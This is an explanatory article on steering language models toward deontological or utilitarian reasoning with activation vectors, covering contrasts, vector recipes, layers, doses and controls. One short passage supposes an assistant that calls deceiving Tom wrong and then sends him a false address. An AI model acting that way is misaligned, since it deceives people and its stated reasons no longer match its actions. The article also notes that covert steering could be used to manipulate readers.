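# Steering language models between deontology and utilitarianism: how it is done, measured and tested

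## The two moral frameworks and what a steering vector changes

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the model's internal state as it writes. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model is computing with, without changing the question or the model's trained weights. Researchers first used the method to control simple properties of text, such as topic and mood, and have since applied it to moral reasoning. There, they try to push a model's answers toward one of two moral frameworks, which in this literature means theories of what makes acts right. Deontology judges an act by duties and rules, while utilitarianism judges it by its effect on welfare.

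Most of the evidence comes from three studies, all on open-weight models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) tried to set a model to a chosen mixture of the two frameworks. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) looked for internal directions that separate questions about rules from questions about outcomes. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tested whether a vector built for one framework has any effect that a vector built for the other does not.

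### One verdict, two sets of reasons

Tom asks his friend Anna where his sister is staying. Anna knows the address, but if she gives it to him he will want a lift there, and she would rather spend the evening at home. She could say she doesn't know. A Kantian deontologist would advise her not to, because the lie works only if Tom trusts her, and she would be using that trust for her own convenience. A utilitarian would give the same advice for different reasons. Tom would waste hours calling people to find his sister, he may well discover the lie, and the damage to the friendship would outweigh Anna's quiet evening.

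If the case changes so that Tom means to kill his sister, the utilitarian reverses the verdict and approves of the lie, because it saves a life. The Kantian's reason is unchanged, since Anna would still be deceiving Tom. On a strict reading the lie is still wrong, though she may refuse to answer or call the police. Kant defended this strict view in a 1797 essay, and many later Kantians have looked for ways to avoid it. Xu and Sun sketch the same two cases, a lie to a friend and a lie that saves a life, and conclude that the reasons given in an answer show which framework it follows.

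Deontology holds that duties can require or forbid an act regardless of its consequences. Kant, whose version Xu and Sun test, judges an act by the principle behind it and asks whether the person could will that everyone act on that principle. If everyone lied whenever the truth was inconvenient, nobody would believe such answers, and Anna's lie would stop working. Kant also forbids treating a person merely as a means. Neither idea is the same as obeying rules in general. A teacher who follows school policy because it is the policy has not given a Kantian reason, and Xu and Sun's scoring guide gives no credit for generic rule following. One of Shi's test questions cites the social rule that people should be careful around animals they don't know, which has little to do with Kant's theory, so she writes of "rule-based" and "consequence-based" framing and uses the theories' names only for the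 theories themselves.

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the available one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone it affects. Anna has to add up the consequences for Tom, his sister and herself, and lying does not count against an act in itself. Rule utilitarianism instead applies the welfare test to general rules and has people follow the best ones, so a rule utilitarian can sound much like a deontologist. Utilitarianism also requires adding up welfare across people, which makes it more specific than weighing costs against benefits. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) places 20 established dilemmas on an axis from cost-benefit reasoning to rule following, and treats the ends of that axis as only roughly utilitarian and deontological.

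### From a question to a next word

The models in these studies are all transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that both Shi and Xu and Sun used, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in:

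h_after = h_before + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Heads move information between positions. By the time the model reaches the last token of "is this action acceptable?", they can have carried forward what the action was and who got hurt. The feed-forward part then works on each position of the updated stream separately. Each of its thousands of units responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a contribution. Yuan and colleagues intervene between these two parts, where heads that matter for both frameworks feed units that matter for only one.

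After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix and obtains one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits, written z, into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The denominator is the same for every token, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "acceptable" has a logit of 2 and "unacceptable" a logit of 1, "acceptable" is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. If the gap grows to 2, it is about 7.4 times as likely. To generate a moral argument, the program repeatedly picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

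### The steering equation

Steering changes the residual stream partway up the stack:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and v is the steering vector, a list of numbers of the same length as h. The number α sets how much of v to add. When α is zero, the model runs as usual, and a negative α steers it in the opposite direction. The arrow means that the new h replaces the old one, so later layers compute from the new h. Researchers obtain v by comparing the model's activations, the internal values it computes during a run, on two sets of prompts that differ in the property they want to control.

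The effect on the output is easy to calculate if a researcher adds αv to h after the last layer and we ignore the rescaling step that transformers apply there. The logit of token i is the dot product of h with w_i, that token's column of the output matrix, so it changes by α(w_i · v). When α is positive, this raises the logits of exactly those tokens whose columns have a positive dot product with v. No such formula exists for earlier layers. The added vector stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues explain, but the remaining heads and units respond to it nonlinearly, so researchers have to run the model to learn the effect. The method assumes that some concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving h along one of them brings more of that concept into the text.

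Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, simplified the method and called their version activation addition. Earlier work had found steering vectors for language models by gradient descent, a numerical search that had to be repeated for each new vector. Turner and colleagues instead ran a model on the prompt "Love" and again on "Hate", took the difference in activations, and added it while the model continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model wrote a declaration of love where the unsteered model had written an insult. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions from GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, turned to weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

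A single pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways besides the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer that showed a behaviour and the other with the answer that showed its opposite. They added the average at every position after the user's prompt. The vectors for moral frameworks are made with methods based on this one.

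The same experiments also compared steering with prompting. Unlike a prompt, a steering vector leaves the model's input text unchanged, and its strength can be adjusted. One of the seven behaviours tested was corrigibility, in this case consenting to let people modify the model. On 50 test questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. An instruction to be corrigible raised that to 0.79, the vector alone raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. The sycophancy vector, which was meant to raise the sycophancy score, instead lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Steering therefore works for some behaviours and not others, so a good result on corrigibility doesn't guarantee that it will work for ethics.

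Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model and less than five minutes on one to compute a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and can be combined with prompting. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which a chat window does not give, and this is one reason researchers use open models for this work.

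### Why set a model's moral framework

Xu and Sun connect the work to steerable pluralism, which aims to build models that can take whichever perspective a user requests. Someone who asks for the Kantian case against a decision should get that case and not a blend. Yuan and colleagues suggest two further uses: assistants that respect a particular user's values, and social-science simulations in which models stand in for people. Such simulations are of little use if all the simulated people reason alike, and unsteered models lean utilitarian. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on everyday dilemmas, the three models gave utilitarianism as their basis in 59% to 82% of usable answers.

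Shi uses steering to study why models answer differently when a question mentions a rule than when it mentions outcomes. The difference might reflect some internal structure or only sensitivity to particular words. Finding a direction that tracks the framing does not settle this, because the direction can correlate with the input without affecting the answer. Adding it to the residual stream is a stronger test, because a shift in the answer shows that the later layers respond to it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) also used steering to study how models reason, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but its vectors contrast stable with unstable lines of moral reasoning rather than one framework with another.

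Someone could use the same control to manipulate people. Xu and Sun cite a 2023 finding that a chatbot's moral advice influences its readers' own judgments. Steering also leaves no trace in the model's prompt.

### Name, reasons, verdict, conduct

Suppose Anna asks a model steered toward deontology about her problem. The steering might have changed the framework named in the answer, the reasons applied, the verdict, or the model's later actions. Any of these can change without the others, and the studies do not all measure the same one.

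The easiest thing to count is which framework the model names. Yuan and colleagues do this by having the model give a verdict, "Morally Acceptable" or "Morally Unacceptable", and then a one-sentence reason that must open by naming deontology or utilitarianism as its perspective. Their "decision points" are the places inside the model where the computation branches toward one perspective or the other, not the verdict. The named framework usually fits the reason, but not always. Human annotators checked 100 answers from each of two models and found that the two matched in 81% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 85% for Vicuna-7B.

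Xu and Sun score the reasons a model gives for its choice. Another language model grades each answer twice, from 0 to 1, once for how far it applies Kantian deontology and once for how far it applies act utilitarianism. In one case, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's procedure or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo-3-7B chose the procedure. Its answer named no theory but cited fairness, harm to an innocent student and trust in the school, and it scored 0.83 on both frameworks. When instructed to apply Kantian deontology, the model made the same choice but gave almost completely different reasons, scoring 1.00 for deontology and 0.00 for utilitarianism.

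A model's verdict can change before the model gives any reasons. Shi measures this by asking whether an action is acceptable and comparing the probabilities of words such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the next token. These probabilities can shift without reversing the judgment, because the same word may remain more likely. The shift may also come from something other than moral stance, such as a general tendency to answer yes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* addresses that problem by having models state a decision in free text, without listed options, and having a second model record which course they chose. Even a verdict recorded without this bias reveals little about which framework the model is following when both frameworks agree, as they do on Anna's first lie.

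Conduct is what the model does when it can act. An assistant with access to Anna's messages might explain that deceiving Tom is wrong and then send him a false address. Shi says she has not shown that steering gives control over any downstream task of independent interest. Like Shi, Yuan and colleagues and Xu and Sun worked from written answers and token probabilities. None of the three studies gave a model the chance to act on its moral advice.

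## Choosing the contrast and computing the direction

A steering vector depends on its contrast, the two conditions whose activations a researcher compares. Any difference between them can end up in the vector, including ones the researcher never thought about.

### What each contrast varies

Xu and Sun first gave the model a neutral instruction that asked for a decision and a short explanation. They then ran the same situation with an instruction to apply Kantian deontology, followed by a definition of the theory. Subtracting the neutral activations from the Kantian ones gives a target-versus-neutral vector. Only the Kantian prompt asks for an ethical theory, so the vector contains both a general request to apply one and the specific request for Kant's. Philosophers of science call such an intervention fat-handed, because it changes a second variable that also affects the outcome. The Kantian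 prompt is also longer. To test the effect of the extra text alone, Xu and Sun built a control vector from a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions.

The method resembles persona vectors, a 2025 technique for steering character traits. As Xu and Sun describe it, that technique compares system prompts that elicit a trait with prompts that suppress it. Because both prompts mention the trait, the effect of mentioning it largely cancels out, which would not happen if one of the prompts were neutral.

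Comparing the Kantian instruction directly with the utilitarian one gives a between-framework vector. Adding it steers toward Kant, and subtracting it steers toward utilitarianism. Both prompts ask for a theory and include a definition, so the subtraction removes these shared features. The vector still contains the choice of theory, but it also contains differences in vocabulary, because a definition of Kant's theory will mention duty or universal law and one of utilitarianism will mention welfare. Steering with the vector may do little more than make those words more likely.

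Shi varies the question instead of the instruction, and balances her rule-worded and consequence-worded questions across permissive and prohibitive judgments. Otherwise the rule-worded questions might mostly concern forbidden acts, and the vector would partly represent disapproval. Such a vector might not be specific to ethics. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) added a direction for positive or negative stance to 14 models. This raised every model's evaluations in moral, other normative and purely descriptive sentences.

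Yuan and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change the model. They have it answer once with part of its deontological pathway blocked and once with part of its utilitarian pathway blocked, and they average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. Because the prompt is the same, the vector cannot reflect a difference in instructions, but it can reflect any other difference between the two answers. One such difference is probably the name of the framework, because Yuan and colleagues chose each pathway's feed-forward units by their alignment with the first token of that name.

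### An example in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the contrasts differ. Let the first number measure how strongly the prompt asks for some framework, and let the second measure which one, with positive values for Kant and negative values for utilitarianism. A researcher runs two situations under each instruction and finds these activations:

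- neutral: (0, 0) and (1, 0)
- Kantian: (3, 1) and (4, 1)
- utilitarian: (3, −1) and (4, −1)

In both situations, subtracting the neutral activation from the Kantian one gives (3, 1), and subtracting it from the utilitarian one gives (3, −1). These are the two target-versus-neutral vectors. Subtracting the utilitarian activation from the Kantian one gives the between-framework vector, (0, 2).

The first two are mostly the same vector. Xu and Sun split any such pair into a shared component s and a specific component d:

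v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

Here s is (3, 0) and d is (0, 1). The vectors s + d and s − d each have a squared length of 10, and the shared component s accounts for 9 of it. Their cosine, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, is (3 · 3 − 1 · 1)/10 = 0.8. The between-framework vector is 2d, which has no shared component.

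Now suppose the later layers turn these two numbers into an answer whose Kantian score rises with their sum and whose utilitarian score rises with the first minus the second.

| Vector added | Change in Kantian score | Change in utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian versus neutral, (3, 1) | +4 | +2 |
| Utilitarian versus neutral, (3, −1) | +2 | +4 |
| Between frameworks, (0, 2) | +2 | −2 |

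A researcher who tracked only the Kantian score would count the first vector as a success and might miss that the vector for the opposing theory also raises that score, by half as much. The real vectors that Xu and Sun built share even more of their direction than the two in this example.

The between-framework vector also has a drawback. Adding it to the neutral activation (0, 0) produces (0, 2), which represents a leaning toward Kant but no request for a framework. No prompt in the example produces that state, so the data don't show how the later layers would respond to it.

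### Three ways to compute the vector

The simplest recipe is the average difference that Panickssery and colleagues used. For N pairs of activations, where h⁺ comes from the target condition and h⁻ from the other, it is

v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the single vector v that brings h⁻ + v closest to h⁺, measured by the average squared distance. Setting the derivative of that distance to zero gives 2v − 2E[h⁺ − h⁻] = 0, where E stands for the average, so v must be the mean difference. The proof holds for any data with finite means, but it concerns distances between activations, not the text the model then writes.

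It also covers only the move from the negative side to the positive side. On test questions where a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model already preferred the target answer, Im and Li found that adding the mean vector for corrigibility lowered that answer's average probability by 44 percentage points. A Kantian vector might likewise make a model less likely to give a Kantian answer it already preferred.

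A different recipe uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most. Applied to the pairwise differences, it gives very different results depending on whether the software first subtracts their average. Write δ for the mean difference and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the individual differences scatter around δ. Without the subtraction, the method finds the leading direction of

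δδᵀ + Σ

and this is close to δ whenever δ is long compared with the scatter. With the subtraction only Σ remains. The method then finds the direction in which the pairs vary most among themselves, and the mean difference has gone. In the example above every Kantian difference is (3, 1), so Σ is zero and the centred version gives no direction at all.

This probably explains why two studies got such different results with the method. Xu and Sun did not centre the differences, and their principal directions had a cosine of at least 0.9995 with the mean vectors. Im and Li describe the centred version, and in their tests it did much worse than the mean. On corrigibility questions, the target answer had an average probability of 0.86 with the mean vector and 0.64 with the principal direction.

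*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that centres each pair on its own midpoint. Each pair then contributes half its difference and the negative of that half, so the mean difference is the same as without centring. Principal directions have no sign, because v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* therefore projects both sets of activations onto the line and flips the vector if the positive set scores lower on average. Without such a check, a vector labelled Kantian could steer toward utilitarianism.

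Some researchers apply the analysis to the activations themselves instead of their differences, which is riskier. For the four Kantian and utilitarian points above, the main direction is (0, 1), which correctly separates the frameworks. If the two situations were five units apart instead of one, the main direction would be (1, 0), which separates the situations instead of the frameworks.

The last recipe trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. A logistic probe estimates the probability that an activation came from the Kantian condition as

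P(Kantian | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the estimates fit the data, and the researcher then uses w as the steering vector. Im and Li showed that when training starts from zero, the first step moves w exactly in the direction of the mean difference. Later steps can turn it away, because they give more weight to the examples that are hardest to separate. In the example, the closest neutral and Kantian points are (1, 0) and (3, 1). With long training and no penalty on large weights, w approaches the direction (2, 1) instead of (3, 1). The cosine between those two is still 0.99.

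The length of w reflects the training procedure and must be reset by hand. One common method sets it to the standard deviation of the activations along w, but Im and Li found that this made the vector much shorter than the mean difference. They think this is why it had less effect on multiple-choice questions, where the mean vector did best on all seven behaviours they tested. On open-ended questions, where GPT-4 scored the answers, the probe did better on three of the seven. For corrigibility, the gap between steering up and steering down was 7.6 points on a ten-point scale with the probe and 2.3 with the mean. The proof about the mean difference therefore does not show which method steers best in practice.

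For moral frameworks, the choice between probe vectors and mean vectors has mattered little so far. Xu and Sun's probe vectors had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with their mean vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found similar evidence for other behaviours. It measured how well the positive and negative activations separate in 36 datasets, along the mean difference and along the directions of two trained classifiers. Better separation predicted more reliable steering, whichever direction was used to measure the separation.

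### Steering with single features

A sparse autoencoder offers another source of directions. It is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

h ≈ Σ_i f_i(h) d_i + b

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(h) is its strength, which is zero for most features for any given h. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognizable concept, whereas a mean difference combines many. To steer the model, they add one or more of the d_i to the residual stream.

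In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are the five concerns of moral foundations theory, which describes what people care about morally. Unlike deontology and utilitarianism, they are not theories of right action. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues first computed a mean difference between scenarios that involve it and scenarios that only break a social convention. They ranked the features by their cosine with this vector and steered with the sum of the top ones. To find out what each feature responds to, they ran the model on 50,000 web documents and collected the passages that activated the feature most. GPT-5.1 summarized the passages, and people checked the summaries. Both the mean vectors and the selected features shifted the models' moral answers in predictable directions.

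Because the ranking depends on a mean difference, it can inherit the flaws of the contrast. Suppose a sparse autoencoder found the two axes of the example exactly, with one feature for "a framework is requested" and another for "Kant". Ranked against the target-versus-neutral vector (3, 1), the request feature has a cosine of 0.95 and the Kant feature only 0.32, so the researcher would steer with the wrong one. Ranked against the between-framework vector, the Kant feature comes first. Unlike with a plain mean difference, a researcher can read the passages that activate each feature and discard features that respond only to vocabulary.

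### The situations behind the vector

The situations used to compare the conditions change the vector far more than the recipe does. Xu and Sun used two published collections. MoReBench contains dilemmas written by experts, and Xu and Sun also took their definitions of the frameworks from it. MoralChoice contains scenarios with two possible actions, sorted into high and low moral ambiguity. The average cosine between vectors from the two collections was only 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, while two samples from the same collection gave almost the same vector. Moving the instruction from before the situation to after it changed the vector about as much as switching collections did, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.84.

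Researchers can use either collection this way without labels for deontological or utilitarian answers, because the instruction supplies the framework. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by contrast, introduced ETHICS, a benchmark with separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality, each with its own labels. For the utilitarian part, crowdworkers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in the scenario.

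These items describe how one person feels rather than which act is right, and often nobody in them has a choice to make. Someone who finds a wallet may well find it more pleasant to keep the $200 inside than to hand it in, but a utilitarian would also count the owner, who may need the money more. A direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant scenarios could therefore track good fortune or a cheerful tone instead of the sum of everyone's welfare.

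Yuan and colleagues used these labels in one step of their method, finding the attention heads relevant to each framework. For utilitarianism, they asked the model "Which of the following situations is more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective?" and kept the heads whose output predicted the answer. For deontology, they asked whether an action was "morally acceptable from a deontological perspective". The two searches therefore differed in task as well as framework, because the first question required comparing two situations and the second required judging a single action.

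Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that the deontology items also fail to measure what they are meant to. The items test whether a model can follow certain rules, many of which a rule utilitarian also accepts. The theories differ in how they select their rules, which the items do not test. The two authors, who trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue parts. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarian pairs, and found that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontological ones needed more context. Another 18% of the deontological items could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible, without any ethics.

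With samples of 100, these percentages could be several points too high or too low. For steering, the mismatch between task and theory matters more than the mislabelled pairs. Random label errors mostly make a direction less precise, whereas a question about pleasantness gives a precise direction for pleasantness rather than for the moral theory.

Yuan and colleagues took the situations for their steering directions from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They used 14,167 posts to compute the directions and another 495 to test them. The posts are closer to ordinary moral life than trolley problems are, but they usually give only the poster's account. The model being steered received summaries instead of the original posts. GPT-4o-mini wrote these summaries to remove irrelevant detail, so its output also determined which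 facts counted as morally relevant.

### What framework probes respond to

A probe that predicts the right answers to deontology questions from a model's activations may not have found a representation specific to deontology. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) tested this with the five parts of ETHICS on six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best probes were right about 84% of the time on utilitarianism and 95% on virtue. They then tried each probe on the other parts. The deontology probe scored 67% on virtue questions, while the commonsense probe scored 51% on justice questions, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues took this uneven transfer as evidence that the models do not reduce all of ethics to a single scale from bad to good.

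Each part, however, used its own question template. Utilitarian prompts asked which of two scenarios was preferable, deontological prompts asked whether a scenario should occur, and commonsense prompts asked whether something was morally acceptable. A probe that relied on patterns in one template would fail on the others whether or not the model distinguishes the frameworks. Xu and colleagues later reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly, so they concluded that the probes depend partly on surface wording. They still regard the uneven transfer as sound, arguing that surface cues would have transferred evenly. That argument holds for cues common to all the templates, but cues specific to one template would transfer well to similar templates and badly to the rest.

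They also steered with the probe directions. This changed how often the model chose option A over option B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. All the prompts labeled the answers A and B, so the probes may have partly learned to predict the letter. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) states a similar limitation for its own probes, which show where moral information is readable but not whether the model uses it.

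Xu and colleagues also looked for scenarios on which the deontology probe and the utilitarianism probe confidently disagreed, and had the models answer each one ten times. The answers varied more on these scenarios than on the others, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. Harder scenarios could produce both the disagreement and the variation, and Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so this result does not establish that two frameworks compete inside the model. The disagreement itself is also hard to interpret, because each scenario comes from a single template and at least one of the two probes is therefore applied outside the template it was trained on. The paper's transfer tests had shown that probes remain confident there even when they are wrong.

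A second 2026 paper by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, written for a workshop, used interventions instead. According to Xu and Sun's summary, directions computed by contrasting one moral framework with another were interchangeable across eleven models and six moral systems. Their effects passed through a shared subspace of only a few directions, which the workshop paper links to endorsement, or how far the model approves of something. The abstract of *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, probably a version of the same work, gives 13 models. It also reports that each moral system has its own distinguishable direction within the subspace, and that the subspace already exists before fine-tuning.

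Two directions can therefore look different in the activations and still have much the same effect when a researcher adds them. In the example, (0, 2) may separate the Kantian activations from the utilitarian ones perfectly but mainly change how strongly the model approves of the act. Comparing the two frameworks directly removes the request that both instructions share, but researchers have to balance approval separately, as Shi does with her permissive and prohibitive questions.

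## Choosing the layer, the token positions and the dose

The effect of a steering vector depends on where a researcher adds it and how strongly. The same vector may leave every answer unchanged at one setting and reduce the answers to repeated words at another.

### Finding a layer

If the vector is added near the last layer, few layers remain to process it, so its effect is close to directly raising the logits of certain tokens. If it is added near the first layer, the model may not yet have combined the words of the dilemma into a representation that a moral-reasoning vector could act on. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 10 of 28, while Xu and Sun used layer 20 of 32 in all three of their models.

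Shi chose her layer with the Fisher discriminant ratio. At each layer she projected the activations for held-out questions onto the steering direction, which gives one number per question, and calculated

J = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the rule-worded and consequence-worded questions, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. The ratio is large when the averages are far apart compared with the spread around them. In Qwen it peaked at 5.58 in layer 10 and fell below 1 by layer 15. If the two groups have equal variance, a ratio of 5.58 means their averages are 3.3 standard deviations apart, and a ratio of 1 means they are 1.4 apart.

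The ratio measures how easily a question's wording can be read from a layer, not how much steering there changes the answer. Shi also added the layer-10 direction at each layer from 6 to 15 and compared its effect on rule-worded and consequence-worded questions. The two effects differed by 2.0 logits at layer 10, but by 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.2 at layer 15, where the ratio was already low. Her figures for layer 10 are also inconsistent. For rule-worded questions about permissible acts, one table gives an average shift of +2.0 and another −1.1 at the same coefficient. The sweep is therefore better evidence that adding the direction has an effect at all ten layers than of what that effect is at any one layer.

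Results on other behaviours give more support for choosing by separation. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a similar ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with the coefficient. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed the differences between datasets, which leaves mainly differences between layers and models. In a simulation where they knew the true direction of the concept, the ratio closely tracked how well the mean difference had recovered that direction.

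The ratio is less useful for choosing between contrasts. In the two-number example above, the Kantian-versus-neutral vector has a squared length of 10 and the between-framework vector has a squared length of 4. The total variance is 0.5 in both cases, so the ratios are 20 and 8. The Kantian-versus-neutral vector gets the better score even though it mostly represents a request for some theory.

A researcher can also try several settings on a few development questions and keep the best, but that setting may have done best by chance. Three of Xu and Sun's vector settings met their standard for a useful effect on four development situations, raising the target framework's score by 0.09 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On eight new situations, the same settings lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07. When one layer stands out from its neighbours, that may also be due to chance. Xu and Sun tried 24 combinations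 of model, layer and dose, and the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by a useful amount in only one, at layer 26 of Llama, and not at layers 24 or 28.

### The last prompt token or every token

Shi adds her vector only at the last token of the prompt. This suits her measurement, which uses only the next-token probabilities at that position. Xu and Sun score whole answers, so they add the vector at the last prompt token and at every token the model generates.

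If a researcher steers the answer to Anna's question only at the last prompt token, the edit can change the first word, and attention heads in later layers can still read from the altered position while the model writes the rest. But every new token starts with an unaltered vector, and the heads can also read from the rest of the prompt, which contains no request for a Kantian answer. Editing every generated token adds the steering vector again each time, hundreds of times in a long answer, which also gives errors more chances to build up.

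Xu and Sun tested how much the last prompt token can steer the model on its own. They ran the model with the Kantian instruction, saved that token's state at every layer, and copied these states into a run with the neutral instruction. They did the same with the utilitarian instruction. The copied states necessarily reproduced the next-token probabilities that each instruction had produced, but the full answers recovered at most a tenth of the difference that the instructions make to the two framework scores. The Kantian and utilitarian states led to identical answers in 9 of 16 runs with Llama, one with OLMo and six with Qwen.

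An instruction therefore seems to work largely through its own tokens, which the model can attend to again as it writes each word. So an experiment on the first word gives only limited evidence about the argument that follows, even when the edit sets that word's probabilities perfectly.

### Why the coefficient needs a scale

The coefficient α has no meaning until it is compared with the length of the residual stream, its norm. Models such as Llama and Qwen rescale the stream to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step, so adding a vector of length 60 matters far more to a stream of length 100 than to one of length 1,000. The useful quantity is

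dose = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where the double bars stand for length. Shi and Xu and Sun both set the length of v to 1, so the dose is simply the coefficient divided by the residual norm. In Shi's Qwen model the norm at layer 10 was about 430, and a coefficient of 60 gave a dose of 0.14. For Llama she chose a coefficient of 2 to match that dose. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, a dose of 0.14 turns the stream by 8 degrees.

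| Study and model | Coefficient | Residual norm | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | about 430 | 0.14 |
| Shi, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | about 14 | 0.14 |
| Xu and Sun, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | about 15 | 0.20 |
| Xu and Sun, OLMo-3-7B | 3 | about 27 | 0.11 |
| Xu and Sun, Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | about 60 | 0.05 |

Dividing the coefficient by the dose gives all the norms except the first. Shi attributes the large norm in Qwen to quantization, a compressed number format that she used to save memory. But she compressed Llama the same way, and its norm was only about 14, so most of the difference between the two models must have another cause.

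Xu and Sun's largest coefficient was 3 in every model of their main experiment, which made the dose four times as large in Llama as in Qwen. The answers reflect this difference. Even at the largest dose, a fifth of the matched pairs of Kantian and utilitarian vectors left the unsteered answer unchanged, word for word, in Qwen, but none did in Llama or OLMo.

Another scale for the dose is the natural norm, which is the length of the average activation difference used to build the vector. In the two-number example, the Kantian-versus-neutral vector is (3, 1), so its natural norm is √10, or about 3.2. Adding the vector at that length moves the neutral activation from (0, 0) to (3, 1), where the Kantian instruction had put it. Xu and Sun's largest dose in the main experiment was only a sixth to a half of the natural norm, so they later repeated the test at one and two times that norm. Shi's direction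 has no natural norm because it comes from a probe.

The natural norm compares the push with the effect of a real prompt, and the fraction of the residual norm shows how strongly the push disturbs the model. A study that reports only the coefficient does not include either measurement.

### Signs of overdosing

Shi increased the coefficient for as long as the shift in the answer kept growing. In Qwen, the shift grew steadily up to a coefficient of 60 and became irregular beyond that, so she used 60 for her main results on verdicts. She also compared each of the 3,584 numbers in the steered stream with its usual range, three standard deviations either side of its average. She found 94.2% within that range and concluded that the steered activations still looked normal. But about 208 numbers fell outside it, compared with about 10 expected under a normal distribution. The check also treats each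 number separately, so it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

Overdosing is easier to recognize in written answers. In Llama and Qwen, Xu and Sun's between-framework vector at eight times its natural norm recovered just under half of the difference that instructions make, but coherence or factual accuracy fell by more than Xu and Sun allowed. In OLMo, every answer ran on until it reached the token limit. Adding vectors at every layer was worse. Each layer's input already contained the shifts from earlier layers, so the shifts compounded, and all three models repeated words until they reached the limit.

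Measuring only the next token would miss this kind of damage, because a model can assign a high probability to "acceptable" and still be unable to write a sentence defending that verdict.

### Controls for every run

The simplest control is the unsteered answer to the same prompt, which serves as the baseline for measuring any shift. Researchers also need random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions, because any sufficiently large disturbance can change an answer. At a coefficient of 40, Shi's vector moved the balance between her acceptable and unacceptable words by an average of 1.7 logits, ignoring the direction of the shift. Two random vectors moved it by 0.8 and 0.6. The steering vector clearly did more, but disturbance alone can produce a good part of a shift that size, and two random vectors are too few to show reliably how much such effects vary.

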